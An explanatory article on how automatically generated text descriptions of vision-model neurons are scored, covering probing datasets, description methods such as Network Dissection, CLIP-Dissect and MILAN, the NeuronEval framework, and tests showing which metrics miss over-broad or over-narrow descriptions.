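# How to score text descriptions of neurons in vision models

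## What a description of a vision neuron claims

A vision network, such as an image classifier, processes a picture through a series of layers, each of which computes many numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The part of the network that computes one such number is a neuron, and the number is its activation. Some neurons have high activations on pictures with something recognisable in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings of a neuron that detects table lamps in a place classifier and one that detects bicycle wheels in an object classifier. Such neurons are the smallest objects of study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers at first looked through them by hand. Several programs now write a short description of every neuron instead, so researchers need a way to tell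 good descriptions from bad ones.

This problem matters in practice because people act on the descriptions. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) used automatic descriptions to look for face-sensitive neurons in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces. They also used descriptions to find neurons sensitive to written words in pictures and deleted those neurons to make a classifier more robust, a procedure that can delete the wrong neurons if the descriptions are wrong.

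### Units, pooling and the probing dataset

Other parts of a network besides neurons also need descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any part of a network that gives a single number for each input. Units include neurons, directions in activation space (fixed weighted sums of the neurons in a layer) and features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Attention heads, which are larger components, fall outside the definition.

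In a convolutional network the usual unit is a channel. The network slides one small filter across the output of the previous layer, and the channel holds the filter's response at every position. That makes a grid of numbers, the activation map, and not yet a single number. Pooling condenses the map. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, take the average over all positions:

a = (1 / (w · h)) · Σ y(k, l)

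where y(k, l) is the map's value at position (k, l), and w and h are the map's width and height. Others take the maximum, and the two can rank pictures differently. Imagine a map of 7 by 7 positions. A picture that drives one position to 49 and leaves the rest at 0 has an average of 1 and a maximum of 49. A picture that puts every position at 2 has an average of 2 and a maximum of 2. Under averaging the second picture activates the unit more, and under the maximum the first does by a wide margin. A text such as "a small round object" could be right about the one pooled unit and wrong about the other.

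In some layers, averaging a map discards nothing that the rest of the network uses. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) points out that ResNet classifiers themselves average each map from the second-to-last layer before using it. In earlier layers, the rest of the network does use the positions, and the paper lists the loss of location as a limitation of its method.

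To learn what activates a unit, researchers have to run a set of images, called the probing dataset, through the network. The unit's activations on all of these images, in order, form its activation vector. Bau and colleagues combined several existing collections into a probing dataset called Broden, which has labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Many later researchers use the validation images from the network's training dataset. Either choice limits what they can find. A unit that responds only to accordions looks inactive on a probing dataset without accordions, and Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if the concept it matches is absent from Broden.

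### Where descriptions come from

Methods for writing descriptions differ mainly in where they get their words. Network Dissection takes them from Broden's labels. It leaves the activation map unpooled and names the unit after the concept whose labelled regions best overlap the regions where the unit is most active. INVERT (Bykov et al., 2023) also needs labelled images, but not marked regions. It searches for the label, or logical combination of labels, for which the unit's activation best separates matching images from all others. Linear Explanations (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as one weight times "dog" plus another times "pet", and fits the weights to predict the unit's activation over its whole range.

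Two methods use CLIP instead of labels. CLIP is a model that maps images and texts into a shared space, where an image lies close to captions that fit it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses it to compare every probing image with every concept in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and chooses the concept whose pattern of matches is most similar to the unit's activation vector. FALCON (Kalibhat and colleagues, 2023) starts from the images that activate the unit most. According to Kopf and colleagues, it crops them to the relevant region, uses CLIP to find the closest captions in a large collection, and drops concepts that also turn up for the least activating images.

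The remaining methods write free-form descriptions. MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues) is a captioning model trained on human descriptions of the image regions that most activate a unit, with 15 images per unit. Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses pretrained models to generate a description from the most activating images. MAIA (Shaham and colleagues, 2024), short for "multimodal automated interpretability agent", uses an AI agent that works with both text and images to investigate a unit. Different methods were published with different scores, so their results can't be compared directly.

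### The claim and its neighbours

A description of unit k is a claim about the function f_k(x), the unit's activation on input x. Oikarinen and colleagues take the description to be a human-readable approximation of this function that distinguishes inputs that cause a high activation from those that do not. Labeling a unit "dog" therefore means claiming both that dog images activate it and that other images leave it inactive.

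Either half of the claim can be false while the other is true. Hernandez and colleagues show a unit in a scene classifier that is active on patches of grass near animals and inactive on grass without them. For the description "grass", the first half is false, because an empty lawn fits the text but does not activate the unit. If cows activate the unit as well as sheep do, the second half is false for "grass near sheep", because a cow in a meadow activates the unit but does not fit the text.

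Kopf and colleagues require only one half of this claim. They assume that a good description describes an input that strongly activates the neuron, and "grass near sheep" meets that standard. The two-sided claim is more demanding but more useful, because someone who plans to delete a neuron based on its description needs to know everything that activates it.

An activation is a number, and the description "dog" also doesn't specify how high that number must be for the neuron to count as active. Network Dissection counts a unit as active at the top 0.5% of its values over all positions in all images. MILAN uses the 15 images that activate the unit most. A weighted sum of concepts needs no cut-off because it predicts a number. To score a plain phrase, the scorer has to choose a cut-off or treat activation as a matter of degree.

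People easily confuse whether a description is true with whether the unit is interpretable at all. Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers about units in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise places. The workers agreed with an existing human interpretation for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 in the first. Some of the other units may not respond to anything people can put into words, and a low score on such a unit is no evidence that a better method would have found a better description.

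The same group showed how easily interpretability disappears. They replaced the 256 units of that last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, by a rotation that leaves all the information in the layer intact, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Each mixture is still a unit, with an activation vector and, if one runs a description method on it, a text. Most such texts ought to score badly. (The 80% counts only concepts in Broden, so a mixture that happened to match some other concept would not show up.)

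Good English is a different matter again. MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

where E is the set of most activating image regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit whatever. The second term favours specific texts. At full strength, with λ = 1, it also punishes common words such as "the" and produces clumsy phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2. That repairs the English at the price of a weaker preference for specific texts. Kopf and colleagues report MILAN descriptions such as "nothing", "white areas" and "similar patterns", all of them readable and none of much help in predicting an activation. In their survey of the parallel work on language models, Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through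 Concept Descriptions*, accordingly list readability under human evaluation, apart from the measures that compare a description with activations.

A description can also cover the unit's effect on the network's output. If g stands for all the layers after the unit's layer, and r(x) for the activations of the other units in that layer, the output is g(f_k(x), r(x)). An input-based description approximates x → f_k(x). An output-based description approximates z → g(z, r(x)), which is how the output changes as an experimenter sets the unit's activation to different values z. For example, "snow" is an equally good input-based description of a unit that is active on snow whether the unit raises the probability of "ski slope" or lowers the probability of "beach". Oikarinen and colleagues consider the two kinds equally important and suggest that an ideal account of a unit would cover both, perhaps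 with two texts. Their framework covers only input-based descriptions, which are more common and also suit directions in activation space that have no direct effect on the output.

### Three hard cases

One of MILAN's failures is a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, which MILAN describes without mentioning the cupcakes. By the two-sided definition, "dog faces" is half right, because dog faces do activate the unit but so do pictures without any dog. The correct description is "dog faces or cupcakes", since either one is enough. Such units are called polysemantic. Feldhus and Kopf report that they are common in language models and give the usual explanation, superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. The two-sided definition covers polysemantic units because it doesn't require a description to name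 a single concept, but the methods handle them less well. Network Dissection can find that one unit detects several concepts, but its analysis keeps only the top-ranked label.

Descriptions can be compared even when a unit responds to a graphical pattern that has no name, because the definition compares descriptions with activations and needs no correct phrase. Bau and colleagues mention a unit in the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet that their program labelled "crosswalk" and a person labelled "horizontal lines". The better description is whichever phrase better separates the pictures that activate the unit from those that do not, though both may be poor. Oikarinen and colleagues use this kind of unit to argue against scoring a description by how close its meaning is to a reference text written by people. That procedure works only if one correct text exists and somebody has found it.

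The third case does challenge the definition. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neuron 136 in the last block of layers of a ResNet-50 into eight equal steps and plotted which classes of image fell into each. They found snow and skiing at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones, and they treat these as distinct roles. "Snow" is a correct description if the cut-off is near the top of the range, but over the whole range it leaves out a large part of what the neuron responds to. The claim therefore isn't definitely true or false until someone specifies which activations count.

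Weak activations are hard to dismiss as noise, because the most activating images account for only a small part of a neuron's effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, the 15 most activating images accounted for 0.258% of a channel's total effect, the top 10% of images for about 31%, and the top half for about 77%. Those 15 images make up only 0.03% of the dataset, so strong activations matter more per image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. The test measures only effects on the output, so it doesn't show what the weak activations respond to.

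A description that covers a unit's whole activation range can become too long. Oikarinen and Weng mention a method by La Rosa and colleagues (2023) that divides the range into five parts and produces a logical formula for each. The resulting descriptions have 15 concepts per unit, which Oikarinen and Weng find rather hard to understand. A description has to be short enough for a person to use, but for some units every short description will be partly false.

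### Why scoring needs new images

Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the images used to score a description should not overlap with those used to write it. A method that searches a long list of words will find one that matches the activations partly by luck, and scoring the description on the same images inflates its score.

Suppose a method picks the word with the highest correlation to a unit (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) from 20,000 words that have nothing to do with it. On 100 images, chance correlations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the highest of 20,000 independent draws is roughly four standard deviations above the mean. The chosen word would have a correlation near 0.4 on those images, but its expected correlation on new images would be 0. With 50,000 images, the highest chance correlation would be near 0.02. Real word lists contain many near-synonyms,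 so there are fewer independent draws and the highest chance correlation is lower, but the danger is still greatest for methods that use only a handful of top images.

Oikarinen and Weng randomly split the probing dataset for Linear Explanations into 70% for fitting the description, 10% for validation and 20% for the final score, which leaves 10,000 ImageNet images for scoring. Kopf and colleagues generated each method's descriptions from 50,000 training images and used validation images for the comparison. Neither approach helps if the whole dataset is unrepresentative. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the language model BERT that looked interpretable from their top inputs on one dataset but seemed to do something completely different on another. The remedy is to check a description on a second dataset.

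## The common form of the scores: activations compared with a concept

Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost every published score for a unit's description compares the same two lists of numbers, one for the unit's activations and one for the concept. They call this common form NeuronEval and fit the evaluations of 19 studies into it, several only approximately. The form covers both human ratings and automatic measurements. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowd workers the 60 images that most activated a unit and counted how many fitted the label. Network Dissection counts overlapping pixels and uses no raters.

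One of the lists is the activation vector a, whose entry a_i is the unit's activation on image i. The other is the concept vector c, whose entry c_i is a number from 0 to 1 for how far image i shows what the description names. Oikarinen and colleagues define c_i as the probability that the description applies to the image. With human raters, it is the share of raters who say that it does. The score is a function of the two vectors:

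score = s(a, c)

The wording of a description thus affects its score only through the concept vector. If every bird in a dataset is flying, "bird" and "flying bird" have the same concept vector and so get the same score.

Scores of this form can also be used to search for a description. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines the best description of a unit as the concept with the highest s(a, c) among all candidates. The paper calls this the inverse of machine learning, because it looks for a concept that matches a unit instead of training a network to match a human concept.

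### Four choices

Computing such a score requires choosing a metric (the function s), a concept source, a granularity and a probing dataset.

The concept source supplies the values in c. It can be a labelled dataset, human raters, a model that estimates which images fit the description, or an image generator. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced INVERT, uses a labelled dataset. With a generator, c_i is 1 for images made from the description and 0 for the comparison images. Granularity is the size of the unit that each entry in the two vectors represents, usually a whole image but a single pixel in Network Dissection. The probing dataset can be the same for all concepts or vary by concept.

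| Evaluation | Metric | Concept source | Granularity | Probing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | recall | crowd workers | image, cut down to its active region | mixed object and scene images |
| Bau and colleagues | IoU | dataset labels | pixel | Broden |
| Bykov and colleagues | inverse AUC | dataset labels | whole image | ImageNet validation images |
| Oikarinen and Weng | correlation | model | whole image | ImageNet validation images |
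| Kopf and colleagues | inverse AUC, MAD | prompts of generated images | whole image | generated and validation images |

Some researchers have a model predict from the description how strongly the unit will activate. Oikarinen and colleagues treat these predictions, scaled to run from 0 to 1, as labels for the presence of the concept, but a concept can be clearly present in an image that should activate the unit only weakly. For example, the ResNet-50 neuron that is highly active on snow and weakly active on dog-like animals could be described as "snow, and more weakly dogs". Given that description, a simulator could predict 0.9 for a ski slope and 0.3 for a terrier on a lawn, while a rater who has to say whether the description fits would say yes to both. The resulting scores can therefore differ even if neither the rater nor the simulator makes a mistake.

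### Turning activations into 0 or 1

Recall, precision, F1 and IoU require binary activations and binary concept values. Oikarinen and colleagues binarize the activations with a top-percentage threshold. They choose a share α, find the cut-off b such that a share α of the images has a_i ≥ b, and set the activation to 1 on those images and to 0 on all others. With α = 0.05 and 10,000 images, the 500 most activating images count as active. They round the concept values, so an image has the concept if c_i is at least 0.5.

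Oikarinen and colleagues usually choose α separately for each metric, using the value that works best on a small validation set of neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues instead count a language model's neuron as active whenever its activation is above 0.

### The metrics

Let A be the number of images on which the unit is active, C the number that have the concept, and B the number for which both are true. Then

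recall = B / A

precision = B / C

F1 = 2B / (A + C)

IoU = B / (A + C − B)

Recall is the share of images activating the unit that fit the description. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. IoU is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

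None of the four scores depends on how many images neither activate the unit nor fit the description. Accuracy does, because it is the share of images that do both or neither. When a concept is rare, the images that do neither can make up nearly the whole dataset.

F1 and IoU always put two descriptions of a unit in the same order, because

F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

and the right-hand side rises whenever IoU rises. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the choice between them does not matter for comparisons. That is true of single scores but not of averages over units. Suppose one method has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two units, and another has 1 on one unit and 0.05 on the other. The second method has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.5) but the lower mean F1 (0.55 against 0.67).

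Two other metrics use the activations as they are, without a threshold:

correlation = (1/n) · Σ (a_i − mean of a) · (c_i − mean of c) / (σ_a · σ_c)

cosine similarity = Σ a_i · c_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ c_i²)

Here n is the number of images, and σ_a and σ_c are the standard deviations of the two vectors. Correlation is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. Adding 10 to every activation therefore changes the cosine similarity but not the correlation.

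The remaining metrics, AUC and inverse AUC, are based on order. AUC is an average over all pairs of an active and an inactive image. A pair counts 1 if the active image has the higher concept value, 1/2 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise. Inverse AUC swaps the roles of activation and concept. It is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, with ties counted as 1/2. For both metrics, a score of 0.5 means no relation.

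AUC is not very useful unless the concept values are graded. If every c_i is 0 or 1, most pairs are ties, and AUC equals the average of recall and the share of inactive images that lack the concept.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also needs graded values. Instead of rounding at 0.5, one lowers the cut-off for the concept step by step through all the values in c, and works out recall and precision at each step. AUPRC is the sum

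Σ (recall at this step − recall at the previous step) · precision at this step

The score is high if the images with the highest concept values activate the neuron, and if including images with lower values adds more that activate it without adding many that don't.

### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with an invented neuron and a probing dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on pets only, so its thresholded activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The description "dog" has the concept vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). It fits two images, and both activate the neuron, so precision is 2/2. The neuron is active on three images, of which two are dogs, so recall is 2/3. Three images are active, fitting or both, so IoU is also 2/3. The other descriptions work the same way:

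| Description | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", though "animal" is too broad. Precision is perfect even for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other three. The same weaknesses appear in larger tests of many metrics, where correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU do best.

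The size of a correlation depends on how many irrelevant images the probing dataset contains, so correlations from different datasets are hard to compare. On this small dataset, the correlation is 0.71 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 1 for "pet". It is undefined for "animal", because a vector of six ones has a standard deviation of 0. Adding a picture of a car gives "animal" a correlation of 0.35, and adding thousands of pictures without animals raises it to about 0.71, while its IoU stays at 0.5. "Pet" still has the highest correlation in each case.

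### Why papers disagree about "precision"

The definitions above treat the unit's activation as the truth and the description as a prediction of it, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the simulation framing. One can also treat the concept as the truth and the unit as a classifier for it, which is the classification framing. If a picture of a dog doesn't activate a "dog" unit, that is a false alarm by the description in the simulation framing and a miss by the unit in the classification framing. The fractions B/A and B/C swap names between the framings, but their values stay the same. IoU, F1, accuracy, correlation and cosine similarity are the same in both framings. AUC and AUPRC differ, so each has an inverse version.

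Zhou and colleagues use the classification framing, while Huang and colleagues use the simulation framing. Zhou and colleagues' "precision" is the share of a unit's top 60 images that fit the label, or B/A, which is recall in the simulation framing. Yan and colleagues, who also wrote the NeuronEval paper, swap its formulas for precision and recall. They also list Zhou and colleagues as users of recall, although the workers in that study measured precision as defined by the swapped formulas. Bykov and colleagues use "precision" loosely for a high AUC, and their AUC is the NeuronEval paper's inverse AUC. Readers comparing numbers across papers have to check the denominator each time.

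Confusing the two fractions can reverse the conclusion about a unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded AlexNet's activations on the 721,536 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. Of the 60 images that most activated one unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so B/A is 0.98. Zhou and colleagues required 0.75, so by their standard the unit is a butterfly detector. But the dataset has 1,241 images of monarch butterflies, so B/C is only 0.05.

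The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only 60 images count as active, even a perfect butterfly detector can't have a B/C above 60/1,241, which is also about 0.05. In general, B can't be larger than A, so a strict threshold limits precision to at most A/C for any common concept. Gale and colleagues make a stronger case with a much lower threshold, chosen to separate butterflies from everything else as well as possible. At that threshold, the unit is active on at least 82% of the butterflies, but more than 99% of the images that activate it show something else. So "monarch butterfly" describes the unit poorly, even though it fits the images that activate the unit most.

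### Labelled data as the concept source

When people have labelled a dataset, their labels give the concept vector for every concept on the list, so scoring another unit takes only computation. Network Dissection and INVERT both rely on such labels.

In Network Dissection every pixel of every image has an entry in both vectors. Bau and colleagues enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the unit's top-0.5% cut-off. The score for a concept is

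IoU = Σ (pixels marked and labelled) / Σ (pixels marked or labelled)

with both sums over the whole dataset, not image by image. The sums leave out images that have no label of the same category, such as material or object part, because the collections inside Broden do not all label the same things. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and objects that it comes without an explanation. Even well-known examples don't score high. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later study with Network Dissection, presents a unit as an airplane detector at an IoU of 9.0%. Scores can be low partly because a unit marks far fewer pixels than the concept covers. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 3%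 of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.17, even if every marked pixel lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues answer that a different threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This justifies using 0.04 to compare networks, but it doesn't make an IoU of 0.05 good evidence that a particular unit detects a particular thing.

Gale and colleagues examined the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in each of three networks. Buses made up less than 75% of the 60 images that most activated each unit, and for at least one unit, none of the images were of buses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which uses different images. ImageNet also gives each picture only one class, so a picture of a bus behind a taxi may count as a taxi. Still, the unit with the highest pixel overlap for a concept in its network can be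 a poor guide to which pictures contain that concept.

For INVERT, Bykov and colleagues use the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, and add 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the dictionary database WordNet. INVERT chooses the label or combination of labels with the highest inverse AUC. Without a minimum coverage, the search favours concepts that cover few images. For one unit of a ResNet18, it found "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which scores 0.96 and covers 0.3% of the images. When Bykov and colleagues required at least 1% coverage, the best combination, a formula built from "public transport" and "motor vehicle", scored 0.82.

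An advantage of inverse AUC is that it comes with a significance test, the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether activations on images with the concept differ from those on other images by more than chance would explain. Bykov and colleagues use a 5% level, which limits false positives when a single concept is tested. But INVERT picks the best of many concepts, and out of 1,473 labels unrelated to a unit, about 74 would pass at that level by chance.

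Their printed formula also gives no credit for ties. This makes a difference for units that are often exactly 0. The butterfly unit in AlexNet is 0 on more than four fifths of the images, so about two thirds of all random pairs are ties, and an unrelated concept would score about 0.16 instead of 0.5. (Averages over a whole activation map are seldom exactly 0, so the problem should be smaller for the pooled channels in most of INVERT's experiments.)

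Rare labels make the score less certain as well. Yan and colleagues work out how far a score on n images can lie from the true value over all images of that kind. With probability 1 − δ, the error of the inverse AUC is at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2 · ρ · (1 − ρ) · n) )

where ρ is the share of images with the concept. For a single ImageNet class in the validation set, ρ is 0.001 and n is 50,000, and with δ = 0.05 the bound comes to 0.19. The corresponding bound for accuracy has no ρ in it and comes to 0.006. These are worst cases and typical errors are smaller, but in simulations with a concept this rare Yan and colleagues also found that inverse AUC and B/C settled down much more slowly than IoU and B/A. They suggest a change of metric for rare concepts. Accuracy would be the wrong one to change to, however steady it is, because it is steady mainly thanks to the images that have nothing to do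 with either the unit or the concept.

The greater limitation of labels is that they cannot be used to score free text. Nobody has labelled Broden for "snow on a dark roof", so that description has no concept vector. A researcher could use the label "snow" instead, but would then be scoring a different description. Combining labels with logical operators helps only if the dataset has a label for each part of the description. Kopf and colleagues name the need for a labelled dataset as a constraint on INVERT.

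*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human pixel labels with a model's, so descriptions are no longer limited to concepts that people have labelled. On 512 neurons of a ResNet18 trained on images of places, its descriptions scored about as well on average as those from human labels, or better. But the model's labelling mistakes also affect the scores.

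### Evaluations that do not fit

Oikarinen and colleagues list several kinds of evaluation that their framework does not fully cover, including asking people to rate a group of images at once. In their own human check, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. This gives one answer for all 15 images, but the concept vector needs one for each. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that the group question is just a less precise way of asking about each image separately. It is less precise, since raters should answer yes whether 8 or all 15 patches fit, but the two questions aren't quite equivalent. A rater who sees 15 patches side by side may notice a shared pattern of lines that they would miss in any single patch, or may read the phrase into a blurry patch because its neighbours fit. In such cases, asking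 about one image at a time could give different answers, and nobody can recover them from the group rating.

Another approach is to measure how similar a description is to a reference text, which was the main evaluation for MILAN. Crowd workers wrote MILAN's reference texts from the most activating images, so even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the description fits the unit at lower activations. A unit may also have no single correct description, though this is much less of a problem for the output neurons of a classifier, whose correct names are known. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) measures similarity to the class names for those neurons, but notes that this can't be done one layer earlier and measures activations there instead. Similarity to a text is therefore a reasonable way to check a description method on neurons whose correct names are known, but a poor way to score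 descriptions of hidden units.

Output-based descriptions are the most serious omission, as Oikarinen and colleagues concede. A high s(a, c) shows that the unit's activation is associated with a concept, but the rest of the network may not use that activation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticizes Network Dissection for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model, matched the neurons' activations and their effect on the output. For 300 descriptions that had done very well in an earlier evaluation by simulation, the mean F1 between description and activation was 0.56. To test for an effect on the output, they used prompts such as "The year after Y is", which the model completes correctly. They ran the model on two such prompts, copied the neuron's activation from one run into the other, and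 checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. A single neuron may be too small a part of the model to change its answer, and the results could differ for a vision network.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that some of their metrics could be used elsewhere. In a network that generates images, for example, one could compare a unit's activation with the presence of a concept in the generated image. They add that this may matter less than measuring how changing the activation affects the output, which no function of a and c can capture.

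## Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, and the metrics that miss them

In the pet neuron example, we saw that recall can fail to penalize a description that is too broad, and precision can fail to penalize one that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for metrics. Each test starts from a unit with a correct description, spoils the concept vector in a known way and checks whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the metric can't distinguish the correct description from the spoiled one. The tests don't require any text or judgement about meaning.

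### The two tests step by step

The extra labels test imitates a description that is too broad. If C of the n images in a dataset have the concept, those images keep their label of 1, and the test changes the label of each of the other n − C images to 1 with probability C/(n − C). On average, this doubles the number of images labelled 1. In a dataset of 10,000 images where 100 have the concept, each of the other 9,900 has about a 1% chance of gaining the label.

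The missing labels test simulates a description that is too narrow. It sets each entry of the concept vector to 0 with probability 1/2, which removes about half of the labels.

The experimenters compute the score before and after the change and take the difference:

Δs = s(a, changed c) − s(a, c)

Each metric is first rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, so rescaling halves the differences between its scores. A metric succeeds on a unit if its score falls by more than 0.001, regardless of how much further it falls. It passes if it succeeds on more than 90% of units in both tests.

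Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units and on simulated perfect ones. A perfect unit's activation is 1 on every image with the concept and 0 on every other image, so the correct description has a recall and a precision of 1. Doubling the number of images labeled with the concept halves precision and leaves recall at 1, while halving that number halves recall and leaves precision at 1. The simulations used 500,000 images and activation frequencies (the share of images on which the unit is active) of 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

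The real units came from eight settings, six in vision and two in language:

| Network | Units | Data |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, an image classifier | 1,400 output units, some for broader categories | ImageNet |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 hidden units | ImageNet |
| ResNet-18 | 365 output units | Places365, photographs of places |
| ResNet-18 | 512 hidden units | Places365 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 112 concept units | CUB200, photographs of birds |
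| CLIP with linear probes | 112 probes | CUB200 |
| GPT-2 small | 500 output units | web text |
| GPT-2 XL | 500 output units | web text |

A concept bottleneck model is a network with a layer of units trained to detect concepts that people have named, here features such as wing colour. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, trained for the same purpose. The correct concept for all of these units and for the output units is known from training. Hidden units have no known concept, so the experimenters started with the label that had the highest IoU, counting the top 0.5% of activations as active. This gives IoU and F1 an advantage on hidden units, because that label already scores highest on both.

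### Results for 18 metrics

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive images that lack the concept. Inverse balanced accuracy is the average of precision and the share of images without the concept that don't activate the unit. Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the activations with the ranks of the concept values. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the others. "Top-and-random" means that half of the scored images come from the most activating ones and half are random.

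The table gives the percentage of units on which each score fell by more than 0.001.

| Metric | Extra labels, real units | Extra labels, perfect units | Missing labels, real units | Missing labels, perfect units | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7 | 60.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | extra labels |
| AUC | 59.2 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | extra labels |
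| Precision | 99.8 | 100.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 | missing labels |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 99.5 | 100.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 | missing labels |
| Inverse AUC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 60.0 | missing labels |
| MAD | 99.3 | 100.0 | 59.8 | 60.0 | missing labels |
| Accuracy | 70.4 | 69.7 | 23.8 | 60.0 | both |
| Spearman correlation | 49.2 | 44.1 | 64.1 | 67.2 | both |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 60.3 | 43.6 | 87.8 | 100.0 | both |
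| Spearman, top-and-random | 59.8 | 19.7 | 80.0 | 100.0 | both |
| WPMI | 58.8 | 100.0 | 95.9 | 100.0 | borderline |
| Inverse AUPRC | 95.6 | 89.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 | borderline |
| Correlation | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | neither |
| Cosine similarity | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | neither |
| AUPRC | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 | neither |
| F1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | neither |
| IoU | 99.8 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 | neither |

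Broad wording can therefore inflate recall, balanced accuracy, AUC and correlations on top-and-random images. Recall is the extreme case, because no added label can ever lower it. A description such as "a picture of something" has a recall of 1 for every unit. Narrow wording can inflate precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC and MAD. (Oikarinen and colleagues count correlation on top-and-random images as failing only the extra labels test, but its 87.8% on missing labels is also below the pass mark.)

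Precision's 45.7% on missing labels overstates how well it performs. Removing labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so in any single draw it is about as likely to fall as to rise, and most of the results use one draw per unit. Averaging over 100 draws for the ViT-B-16 units lowered precision's share from 47.1% to 38.8% and raised IoU's from 95.4% to 97.2%.

The results also differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. With half of the labels missing, inverse AUC fell for all the CUB200 units, but for only 21% to 50% of the units in the other six settings. MAD fell for 95% and 96% of the units in the two CUB200 settings and for 45% to 50% in the others. The bird concepts in CUB200 are common because Oikarinen and colleagues kept only those present in at least 5% of the images, whereas a single ImageNet class is present in 0.1%.

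On their project page, Oikarinen and colleagues describe the pass mark as 90% in each setting, but some passing metrics fall below that in certain settings. For the output units of the Places365 network, F1 and IoU decreased on only 56.8% of units when half of the labels were missing, and AUPRC decreased on 84.4%. Only correlation and cosine similarity stay above 90% in every setting on both tests.

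A strict activation cut-off may explain the low figure for IoU. Suppose 100 images have the concept, and the cut-off counts 5 of them and no other images as active. IoU is then 5/100, or 0.05. Halving the labels leaves about 50 labelled images. If two of the five active images keep their labels, IoU drops to 2/53, or 0.04, but if three do, it rises to 3/52, or 0.06. Three or more keep their labels in half of all draws, so IoU is about as likely to rise as to fall in the test. With so few active images, the union of active and labelled images is almost the same as the set of labelled images, so IoU behaves like precision.

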